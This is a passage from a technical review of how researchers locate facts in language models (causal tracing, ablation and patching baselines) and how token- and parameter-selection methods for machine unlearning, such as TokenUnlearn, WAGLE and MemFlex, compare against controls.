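The LLaDA result doesn't conflict with Hase and colleagues, because it compares averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues had done. The same layers can have strong tracing effects and edit well on average, even if a fact's own trace doesn't help predict where to edit that fact. In Dream, even the averages for tracing and editing don't match across layers. This may again be partly a ceiling effect, since a rank correlation means little when most layers work about equally well. Even so, a developer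 choosing a layer can't tell from a trace in advance whether a model will behave like LLaDA or like Dream.

The choice of the last subject token held up better. Editing worked best there in LLaDA and Dream, though the first subject token was also good. In a left-to-right model, the full name isn't available before the last subject token. The computation at "Space", for example, can't use the word that follows, whether it's "Needle" or "Shuttle". In LLaDA and Dream the whole name is available at every position, which suggests that this limit isn't the only reason the last token works best. In a smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT, the traces were strongest at the first subject token, but editing there worked 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last one, so following the trace would have led to the worse choice.

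Park and Jo ended up choosing layers by testing every group of four neighboring layers on 500 facts and keeping the group that ranked best for the original and reworded prompts combined. The best groups were layers 4 to 7 for Dream and 7 to 10 for Qwen2.5, the left-to-right model from which Dream's training started, so the best layers to edit can differ even between closely related models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) similarly tests ROME directly on different weight matrices and layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, and cites Hase and colleagues' result as a reason for doing so.

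Testing layers directly doesn't have to take longer than tracing. On one GPU, Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours to trace their 652 facts in GPT-J, and up to about eight hours to edit all of them at eight layers with one method. Direct testing is practical because a model has only a few dozen layers. A developer can't test hundreds of thousands of neurons this way, so methods that edit single neurons still depend on a score to choose them.

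## Errors from masked and noised inputs unlike the training data

Researchers score neurons and trace facts by putting the model into a state it wouldn't reach by itself. Zero-out switches off a neuron, causal tracing adds noise to a name, and some methods for choosing which words to unlearn mask one noun at a time. If the model then stops producing a phone number, it may have lost information it needed. But the altered input may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to it arbitrarily. Both effects can lower the probability of the right digits, and the score measures only their combined effect.

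Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information, from "spoofing", in which the replacement value adds information. That value may make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt. It may also conflict with the rest of the input, so that later layers receive combinations that never occurred in training.

### How a random seed can affect a score

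Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, studied this problem in text classifiers. They first argue that when masking hurts a trained model's performance, the cause is clear, because the researcher replaced some words and the prediction changed. They therefore reject the common complaint that nobody can tell whether masking does harm by removing information or by making the input unfamiliar. In their view, a question about what the model would have predicted if masked text had been familiar is about a different model.

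They themselves object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar input depends partly on other things. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words from a dictionary as positive or negative, then scores each word by replacing it with BERT's mask token. Each score compares the model's prediction for the word with its prediction for the mask token alone. The dictionary contains no mask tokens, so the prediction for the mask depends largely on the model's starting weights, the random seed and the training settings.

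For example, a model might be 95% sure that "awful" is negative. If one training run happens to leave the model 90% sure that a bare mask is negative, masking "awful" lowers its confidence by 5 percentage points. If another run leaves it 30% sure, masking lowers its confidence by 65 points, though both models learned the same thing about "awful". Hase, Xie and Bansal call such scores "socially misaligned", because they don't mean what people take them to mean.

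They compared five ways of removing a word:

- replacing it with the mask token;
- replacing its vector with zeros;
- deleting it, which shortens the text;
- blocking the model's attention to it;
- averaging the predictions over plausible words that another language model fills in.

They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from inputs to BERT and its variant RoBERTa, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was closer to the training distribution. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked attention to them. On film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

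That last result suggests that accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Text with plausible words filled in should look more natural than text full of zeros, but the new words can be evidence for the wrong answer. For example, if a researcher masks "dull" in "a dull film", a language model may fill in "great", and the classifier then gives the wrong answer even though the sentence is ordinary.

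Hase, Xie and Bansal propose a remedy called Counterfactual Training, which makes masked text familiar to the model. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

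Extra training on inputs with most words missing also changed how important words seemed to be. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a random search found sets of words whose removal lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models with the extra training. Hase, Xie and Bansal attribute such differences to inputs unlike the training data, on which it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme. But the extra training also rewards a model for relying on many words instead of a few, so part of the difference may reflect a real change in how the model uses words.

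A developer could train a language model to tolerate switched-off neurons and get cleaner scores, but that training might also change which neurons hold the phone number. The scores would then describe the retrained model, so the developer would have to unlearn the number from that model.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the skew that masking causes in a model's predictions without changing the model. They train a small linear correction on its outputs that moves predictions on masked inputs toward those on the full inputs. In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions, the last with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction often reduced the skew more than retraining did.

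The correction needs $m^2+m$ numbers for $m$ possible answers. That is 20 for a question with four options, but about 2.5 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which exceeds the number of parameters in GPT-2 XL. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest a simpler correction with one scaling factor per answer, but they didn't test the method on open-ended text.

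### Noise compared with a swapped token

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise, as causal tracing does, with swapping in a similar name, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The swapped prompt is ordinary text, so it produces ordinary internal states.

Zhang and Nanda traced 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at the subject's last token. When they added noise to the subject, the scores had a clear peak around layer 16, similar to the middle-layer peak on which Meng and colleagues based ROME. The peak was barely noticeable when they instead swapped in another subject's name. Across the different numbers of layers they restored, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapping names did.

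Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak is an artifact. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the pattern reversed, and swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. The two methods also remove different information. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so layers that recognize landmarks in general score low. Noise hides that information too, which could raise the peak even if it didn't matter that noised inputs are unlike the training data.

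A task whose mechanism researchers had already studied gives clearer evidence. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Attention head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) helps detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads pass information about the repeated name to "name mover" heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it.

Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", then restored one head at a time. Head 0.10 normally helps produce the right answer, but it stood out as harmful on two of their three measures when they added noise, and on none when they swapped the name. The head takes the name's vector as direct input, and the noise largely removed its usual attention from the second "John" to the first.

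The name movers' attention changed as well. On normal prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", and after a swap the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. After noise, they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This alone doesn't prove that noise broke anything, because without a readable second name the model lacks the information to determine which name is repeated, and splitting its attention would be reasonable.

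The next test is harder to explain that way. Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine what the name movers do. After a swap, this brought the preference for "Mary" back to 1.04, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the normal one. After noise, the preference returned only to 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. If noise had only deleted the information that the S-inhibition heads carry, restoring them should have worked about as well in both cases. The noise seems to have disturbed other inputs to the name movers too.

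In a third task, GPT-2 small had to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Noise and swaps identified mostly different heads, and the heads found with swaps agreed better with earlier, more detailed studies. But noise doesn't always do worse. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mention of each name in the sentence about John and Mary, instead of the second "John", both methods found all three name movers on most measures.

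The amount of noise also affects the results. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise, which leaves little to restore. More noise hides the name better but makes the input less like the training data.

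Li and Janson repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject's token vectors with a constant. The constant is the same for every subject, so it contains no information about which one the prompt named. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest figure with noise was 20.2%. For groups of layers centered on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7%, versus 7.0% with noise.

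The constant was trained with an objective that favored high recovery, which partly explains its higher peak. Its lower scores elsewhere are more informative because they suggest that noise inflates the scores of layers that do little. Noise made the MLP peak sharper than a swap did but the attention peak flatter than a constant did, so a researcher can't correct for its effect by simply discounting high scores.

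### How a neuron for fluent text can look like the home of one number

Zeroing makes a particular mistake likely. Consider three neurons, with these activations when the model is about to produce the phone number:

| What the neuron does | Owner's prompt | Average over all text | Same prompt, another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with all fluent text | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Helps with any phone number | 3 | about 0 | 3 |
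| Holds this owner's number | 2 | about 0 | 0 |

Suppose the loss on the correct digits rises by 1 for each unit by which a researcher changes an activation. Setting each of three neurons to zero gives scores of 4, 3 and 2, so the neuron that holds the number scores lowest. Replacing each activation with its average gives 0, 3 and 2. Copying the activations from the prompt with another name gives 0, 0 and 2, which correctly identifies that neuron.

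Swapping names can also give a high score to a neuron that holds the other person's number. Such a neuron might have an activation of 0 on the owner's prompt and 5 on the other person's. Copying the 5 into the owner's prompt would push the model toward the wrong digits and give the neuron a score of 5. Repeating the test with several names should reveal the error, because the neuron would score high with only one of them.

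Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to illustrate the general problem. The model's activations encode that the text is in English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a part of the model affects the answer if that part handles any of this information. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" tests for the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version of the prompt tests for the language. GPT-2's first MLP layer has a large effect on the output whatever the task, so Zhang and Nanda disregarded its high scores when looking for facts.

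Zeroing an irrelevant part can also disturb relevant ones, because all later layers read from the same running vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. When the researchers replaced the other parts with zeros instead of averages, they had to keep more of the model to maintain good performance.

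The table compares five common replacements.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if this part writes nothing? | Credits parts that all text needs |
| Average activation | What does this prompt add to the part's usual activity? | The average may be a value the part never takes, for example if it is always either off or strongly on |
| Noise on the name | Which states can restore an answer when the name is unreadable? | Breaks other computations, and depends on the amount of noise |
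| Activation from a random example | Does it matter that the part responds to this prompt and not another? | Brings in the other example's content, which may clash with the prompt |
| Swapped token | Which parts handle the difference between these two prompts? | Misses what the prompts share, and may credit parts that hold the other answer |

Li and Janson measured how much the choice of replacement matters for attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. For each part, they searched for the constant that harmed the model's predictions least. For the median part, this constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing with zero, 33.0% as much as replacing with the average and 17.7% as much as replacing with a random example. All four replacements remove all the information the part carried about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra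 harm to spoofing. By that estimate, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the effect of zeroing a typical part.

The best constant is less useful for a single phone number. It normally has to work for many prompts, so it can't carry information about any one of them. With only one prompt and one next token, the least harmful constant is the part's actual activation, so every part would score zero.

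The direction of copying also matters. Like zeroing out, spoiling one neuron at a time misses neurons that back each other up, but restoring any one of them in a spoiled run brings the number back. If the model needs two neurons together, spoiling either one removes the number, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the direction with this in mind. They also warn that comparing the right answer's score with the wrong one's after a swap can mislead. The model starts out favoring the wrong answer, so any change that damages the model in general makes it less sure of that answer, which can look like partial recovery.

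### Ordinary activations in unusual combinations

Copying activations from real text can still put a model in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. Taking the first neuron's activation from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gives $(1, 1)$, which the model never produces because it is $\sqrt{2}$ from the center, outside the circle.

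Masked and noised inputs can differ from the training data, which is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But if the altered input activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary text, the experiment can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

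One check is to measure how far the altered state is from ordinary ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this and finds that the lengths of the altered vectors stayed within the model's natural variation. That makes gross disruption unlikely, but it can't rule out a hidden pathway. When the models in Liu and Chen's experiment had to choose between "he" and "she", two such distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying which successes used a hidden pathway, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 where 0.5 is chance. Those successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were, perhaps because the pathway made a small change enough to switch the answer.

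A better check reran the model while keeping each later neuron within its ordinary range for that answer, and measured how much of the preference for the answer disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this check. But it caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual. The standard interventions copied or shifted activations, and none zeroed neurons or added random noise to a name. The 0.8% figure is therefore some reassurance about swaps, but not about zero-out or causal tracing.

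### Is any replacement neutral?

Integrated gradients require the same choice, because the path needs a starting point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the starting point defines what counts as the absence of a feature. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that when the path for input words starts from zero vectors, its early part is off-distribution for a language model, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the score. Neuron scores are also computed by scaling activations up from zero, so they could have the same problem.

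*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a partial solution. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in masks, so its mask token does represent missing information. But ordinary left-to-right models have no such token, and training a model to fill in masked words doesn't train it to handle switched-off neurons. Other methods average over many baselines, while *FRInGe* (2026) uses a baseline at which the model's output is as uncertain as possible.

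Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier by how quickly the classifier's output fell when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, and found that the ranking changed with the replacement values. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where replacing pixels with zeros makes occlusion and integrated gradients optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient optimal. Among existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced less natural images. Picard and colleagues improved this tradeoff with an image optimized to leave the model's last hidden layer at zero, but this still depends on choosing zero activations to represent "no information".

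Zeroing is defensible because every alternative is a choice too. *Compared to What?* (2026), which studies the effects of editing prompts, likens choosing a reference to choosing an experiment's control condition, which depends on the question. A developer who plans to set neurons to zero, as *DEPN* does, has a good reason to score them with zeros, because the score then measures what the edit will do to the phone number, including any off-distribution effects. But the score doesn't identify the neurons that set this number apart from other people's. To find those, the developer should swap in other names. The developer should also measure how zeroing the chosen neurons affects unrelated text.

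## Choosing what to unlearn by masking and entropy

Some unlearning methods use attribution scores to choose words instead of neurons. They score each token in the forget set and apply the forget loss mainly to the highest-scoring tokens. In a sentence that ends with someone's phone number, for example, only the digits are private, and training the model to get words like "contact" or "at" wrong could damage its English.

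Choosing tokens is a different decision from choosing parameters, and a single training step involves both:

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta-\eta\; M\odot\sum_i \omega_i\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the forget loss on token $i$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ has one entry for every weight in the model. The step size is $\eta$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The token weights $\omega_i$ determine what the model forgets. The mask $M$ is 1 for each model weight that may change and 0 for the rest, so it determines where the change happens. Localized unlearning restricts $M$, while token selection sets $\omega_i$ and usually lets every model weight change, so even a perfect choice of tokens doesn't show where the network stores the phone number.

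### How TokenUnlearn scores a token

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, introduce TokenUnlearn, which combines two scores. The first measures how much the prediction of an answer token depends on the nouns in the question. The method runs the model on the question and answer, masks every noun in the question, and runs it again:

$$\Delta_i=\big|\log p_\theta(s_i\mid s_{<i})-\log p_\theta(s_i\mid \tilde s_{<i})\big|$$

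Here $s_i$ is the token, $s_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $\tilde s_{<i}$ is the same text with the nouns masked. If masking lowers a digit's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the digit's score is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

The second score is the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}p_\theta(v\mid s_{<i})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid s_{<i})$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal V$. Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

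Wu and Zhou rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and combine them as $\phi_i = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_i+0.3\,\bar H_i$. In hard selection, the forget loss covers only the 20% of tokens in each sample with the highest $\phi_i$. Soft weighting keeps every token and gives each a weight $\omega_i$ proportional to $e^{\phi_i/0.5}$. Because $\phi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, no token can count more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much as another. Both versions penalize changes in the model's predictions on the retain set.

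Wu and Zhou added these token weights to gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and weighted gradient ascent, which pushes less on tokens that the model already finds unlikely. They measured how readily each model reproduced the exact answers in TOFU after unlearning 10% of the authors. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, this score was 0.81 on the forget set and 0.84 on the retain set before unlearning. Afterward, it was as follows:

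| Method | Forget set, all tokens | Forget set, hard | Forget set, soft | Retain set, all tokens | Retain set, hard | Retain set, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

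Hard selection improved both forgetting and retention for all four methods, including on two other models. The gains were smaller on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Compared with the same methods applied to all tokens, hard selection lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points on biosecurity and 0.7 to 4.5 on cybersecurity, and raised accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.6 to 4.8 points. Soft weighting was less consistent, and sometimes left more hazardous knowledge in place than the unweighted method.

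### Firm memories and uncertain filler

A firmly memorized fact can have very low entropy. Suppose the model assigns four possible names probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is about 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the model instead assigns equal probability to four synonyms, such as "mostly" and "mainly", the entropy is 1.39 nats. The filler word gets the higher score, although forgetting it removes nothing private.

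Wu and Zhou reply that the masking score should catch facts like the name, because the model can't be confident without the nouns in the question. That works if masking those nouns stops the model from predicting the answer. Suppose the model can still guess the name from the visible words, so the name has a normalized masking score of 0.2 and an entropy score of 0. Its combined score is $0.7\times0.2=0.14$, while a filler word with a masking score of 0 and an entropy score of 1 gets 0.30. The name would need a masking score above 0.43 to outrank the filler.

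Phone numbers could easily cause this problem. The model may need the owner's name to produce the first few digits, but those digits may then be enough to predict the rest. Masking the name would hardly change the model's predictions for the later digits, which also have little uncertainty.

TOFU's answers have a similar weakness because they often repeat the question. One answer reads "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". TokenUnlearn masks the author's name in the question, but the name appears again in the answer before "Love Inspired", so the model can still use it to predict the genre. The repeated name could get a high masking score because the model can no longer copy it from the question. The method might then select the name, which the user supplied, instead of the genre, which is the fact to forget.

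Masked questions are also unlike the training data, so some of the change in probability may be an arbitrary response to the masks. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a rise in probability counts as much as a fall. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that masking nouns works less well when a pronoun or an implicit reference carries the information. But they recompute the scores during training, so a name the method misses at first could be selected later if other updates make the model less sure of it.

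### How well entropy finds the answer

In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) argue that grammar usually leaves little choice about words like "the", while a name or an occupation has many plausible alternatives. Their method therefore weights each token by its entropy alone.

They tested this on TOFU answers in which annotators had marked the words that carry the fact. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Entropy reached an AUROC of at least 0.72, while the best score based only on the probability of the correct token reached 0.66. Using different labels, *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) found a lower AUROC for entropy, between 0.67 and 0.68, about the same as for selecting nouns.

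These results are better than the example of the memorized name would suggest. Before unlearning, Koh and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model gave the marked tokens an average probability of 0.957, so it had memorized the facts firmly. But it had trained on the complete answers, so it had probably memorized the filler too and become even more certain of those words. A model that has seen a text only a few times may memorize a striking name and still be unsure which synonym comes next. Entropy may therefore work less well on such text than on TOFU.

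Yüce and colleagues found more direct evidence that strong memorization can keep a scorer from finding the answer. Their method trains a scorer to weight tokens during unlearning, favoring those the model can forget without getting worse on the retain set. When they trained the scorer on the original model, it failed to find the answer because the model predicted the whole text almost perfectly, which left too little to learn from. On a model that had never seen the forget set, the same procedure found most of the answer words. Near-certain predictions also leave little entropy to compare, although this scorer doesn't measure entropy.

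One remedy is to score tokens with other models. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) describes training two assistant models on different parts of the data and selecting the tokens on which their predictions differ. This resembles the never-trained control for neuron scores. But in Yüce and colleagues' test, methods that compare assistant models this way did worse than entropy.

### Does choosing the right tokens improve unlearning?

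Yüce and colleagues also checked whether better token choices lead to better unlearning. They scored each method by the percent reduction in correct answers about the forget set minus the percent reduction for the retain set. Another language model judged the answers, including answers to reworded questions.

They used two forget losses. The plain loss is gradient ascent, $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted token. The saturated loss is $p^{\beta}\log p$, which reaches its minimum at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$ and so stops pushing once the token is unlikely enough. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TOFU:

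| Token weights | Forget loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Plain | 24.8 |
| Entropy | Plain | 39.4 |
| Correct labels | Plain | 39.5 |
| All equal | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 86.2 |

With the plain loss, perfect labels did no better than entropy, even though entropy ranks many tokens wrongly. An experiment with that loss could make a mediocre score look as good as a perfect one. With the saturated loss, perfect labels more than doubled the result, so choosing the right tokens can matter a lot. Each figure comes from a single run.

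None of these three teams tested unlearning with randomly chosen tokens. Wu and Zhou compare their selection only with using all tokens, while Koh and colleagues also compare entropy-based selection with selecting nouns or named entities. A random control matters because hard selection also drops four-fifths of the terms in the forget loss while leaving the retention penalty unchanged, which could protect the retain set whichever tokens remain. Dropping terms less easily explains why forgetting also improved, so that improvement is the best evidence that TokenUnlearn's choices help.

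Wu and Zhou's other experiments don't separate the effects of the masking and entropy scores either. When they varied the weight on entropy from 10% to 60%, performance on the retain set stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. Either the two scores select similar tokens or the exact selection doesn't matter much. Running the method separately with masking alone, entropy alone and a random 20% of tokens would help to show which explanation is right.

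### From tokens to weights

Wu and Zhou argue theoretically that selecting tokens also directs the update to the right part of the model. They assume that changing the weights in certain directions removes the unwanted knowledge, and they call these directions the "unlearning subspace" $\mathcal U$. They also assume that the average of $g_i$, the gradient for token $i$, lies in $\mathcal U$ if the token carries the knowledge and is orthogonal to $\mathcal U$ otherwise. Under these assumptions, gradients from filler words are pure noise, and dropping them improves the update.

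Their proposition adds that a token's masking score is, on average, proportional to the part of its gradient inside $\mathcal U$:

$$\mathbb E[\Delta_i]\;\propto\;\big\lVert P_{\mathcal U}\,\mathbb E[g_i]\big\rVert$$

$P_{\mathcal U}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal U$. The argument for this is a sketch, consisting of an approximation of how the prediction changes when the *context* changes and an assertion that tokens with a large change have *weight* gradients in $\mathcal U$. But a prediction can depend heavily on the question because the model copies a name from it, and that token's gradient would then mostly concern copying.

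The key-value picture of the MLP gives another reason for doubt. For the value vectors in one layer, the gradients of two tokens have the inner product

$$(h\cdot h')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the neurons' activations on the two tokens, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the gradients of their losses with respect to the layer's output. The two weight gradients are at right angles only if one of these factors is zero. Since a typical input activates a large share of a layer's neurons, a digit and a filler word probably have many of them in common. The second factor could still be close to zero, but Wu and Zhou don't measure it.

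They also calculate that keeping 20% of the tokens reduces the bound on noise by 80%. That calculation assumes every token contributes equal noise, so it would hold for any 20% of the tokens, including a random selection. But a random selection would also lose most of the tokens that carry the knowledge.

Even if the assumption were correct, it wouldn't show where the model stores the knowledge, because a direction in weight space can involve a small change to every weight. The theory could justify a choice of $\omega_i$, but a developer who wants to restrict $M$ still needs a way to score parameters.

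### Attention entropy in a neuron score

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, use entropy in a score for neurons. Their method looks for memorized content in a model's hallucinations, meaning statements that trusted documents don't support. It gives each generated token a weight $u_t$ that is higher when the token lacks support and when the model assigns it a low probability across repeated runs with dropout. It then scores neuron $i$ in layer $l$:

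$$I_{l,i}=\sum_t u_t\,w_{l,t}\,\big|h^l_{i,t}\,g^l_{i,t}\big|,\qquad w_{l,t}=e^{-\beta E_{l,t}}$$

The sum covers the tokens the method flags as hallucinated. $h^l_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation, and $g^l_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to that activation. $E_{l,t}$ is the attention entropy, which is low when the layer's attention concentrates on a few earlier tokens. Low attention entropy raises the score here, whereas TokenUnlearn uses the entropy of the model's predictions, and high entropy raises its score.

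The weight $w_{l,t}$ is the same for every neuron in a layer, so it can't show which neuron matters for a given token. Although the method uses this weight to choose parameters, it acts only as another token weight, changing how much each token counts when the method adds up the neuron scores.

The method selects 1% of the MLP neurons in each layer and trains gates that turn their activations down, without changing the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the neurons, using TOFU with 10% of the authors as the forget set. They scored each one by the average of forgetting and general utility.

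| Choice of neurons | Score |
|---|---|
| Random, same number in each layer | 0.728 |
| Random, matched for activation | 0.736 |
| Random, matched for gradient | 0.743 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.759 |
| Full method without attention entropy | 0.757 |
| Full method | 0.770 |

These controls are much better than those for the token methods. Neurons chosen by the score are more useful than randomly chosen ones, and attention entropy adds 0.013, about three times the standard deviation between runs. But most of the performance doesn't depend on which neurons are chosen. In a separate test, gating random neurons scored 0.720, higher than nine of the ten other unlearning methods in the paper's main comparison.

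Zhang and colleagues also copied the original model's activations back into the selected neurons, which restored 62.8% of the unwanted behavior. Doing the same with other neurons restored 8.7%. The design of this comparison favors the selected neurons, because only they have gates, so restoring their activations undoes the edit. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their selected neurons, which is far more than chance would produce, but the set still varied between runs. The paper's plot linking hallucinated tokens to a few dominant neurons uses simulated data with that link built in.

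The gated model was harder to retrain on the forgotten material than one unlearned with NPO, taking 820 steps instead of 290 to recover 90% of its original performance. Still, jailbreaking recovered 38.4% of the material.

This method also struggles with confident memories. It selects prompts partly by the entropy of the first predicted token, and in one test entropy alone identified only 58.6% of the confident, unsupported statements. Adding the check against documents raised this to 73.4%. A real phone number is even harder to detect because it is correct and a trusted document may confirm it, so nothing marks it as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must specify which accurate content to remove.

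## Unlearning in located parameters compared with random ones

A developer who has chosen which words to unlearn still has to choose which parameters may change. WAGLE and MemFlex use gradients to score parameters and select them. To see whether the score helps, a researcher can run the same unlearning method on the same number of randomly chosen parameters. If that works equally well, any benefit comes from changing fewer parameters, and it doesn't matter which ones.

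### How WAGLE and MemFlex choose parameters

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score every weight in the model:

$$S_i \;\propto\; \theta_i\, g^f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_i\, g^f_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight, and $g^f_i$ and $g^r_i$ are the derivatives of the forget loss and the retain loss with respect to it. The first term estimates how much scaling the weight slightly changes the forget loss. The second term corrects this estimate on the assumption that the model must keep its retain loss as low as possible. The user sets $\gamma$ as a substitute for the curvature of the retain loss.

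For TOFU, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$, which multiplies the retain term by a million. For a weight of 0.02, the retain term is then the larger term in the score whenever the retain gradient exceeds $2\times10^{-8}$. WAGLE ranks weights by the absolute size of the score, so a weight with large gradients on both the forget and retain sets can rank high whether or not forgetting and retaining conflict there. Jia and colleagues also found that unlearning worked best when they updated 80% to 95% of the weights, which is a weak form of localization.

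MemFlex scores whole modules. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes its models with LoRA, which trains small matrices attached to frozen weights. To score these modules, MemFlex replaces the answer to a forget-set question with a random one and computes the gradient of the loss. It repeats this five times and averages the results. Random answers help when the model knows the right answer very well, because the gradient for the right answer is then close to zero, while the gradients for random answers still push the right answer's probability down.

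MemFlex computes a retain gradient in a similar way. It then selects the modules whose forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from the retain gradient:

$$\cos\big(G^{f}_i,\,G^{r}_i\big)<\mu \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert G^{f}_i\rVert>\sigma$$

Tian and colleagues tested MemFlex on a benchmark where a model should, for example, forget an author's home address but remember the author's awards. They report that MemFlex improved success by an average of 7.97% over existing methods, but none of the baselines they describe updates randomly selected modules.

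Jia and colleagues compared the weights WAGLE selects with randomly selected weights in their TOFU experiments. With NPO, WAGLE's weights gave an average forgetting score of 0.960 and an average utility of 0.619, while random weights gave 0.955 and 0.423. WAGLE seems to preserve far more utility at nearly equal forgetting.

### Why one stopping point can mislead

The longer unlearning runs, the more it usually damages other knowledge, so a comparison depends on when each run stops. Forgetting scores of 0.955 and 0.960 are both close to the maximum of 1. If a run continued after the model had forgotten nearly everything, the model would keep losing utility while its forgetting score hardly changed.

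Updating random weights may have reduced the model's utility more because unlearning went further in that run. Updating a random selection of most of the weights should have much the same effect as updating all of them, but utility was 0.423 with the random selection and 0.562 with all weights. Such a large gap suggests that unlearning did not go equally far in the two runs.

Lee and colleagues therefore compare methods along a whole curve. They measure memorization by extraction strength:

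$$\text{ES} \;=\; 1-\frac{k}{|y|}$$

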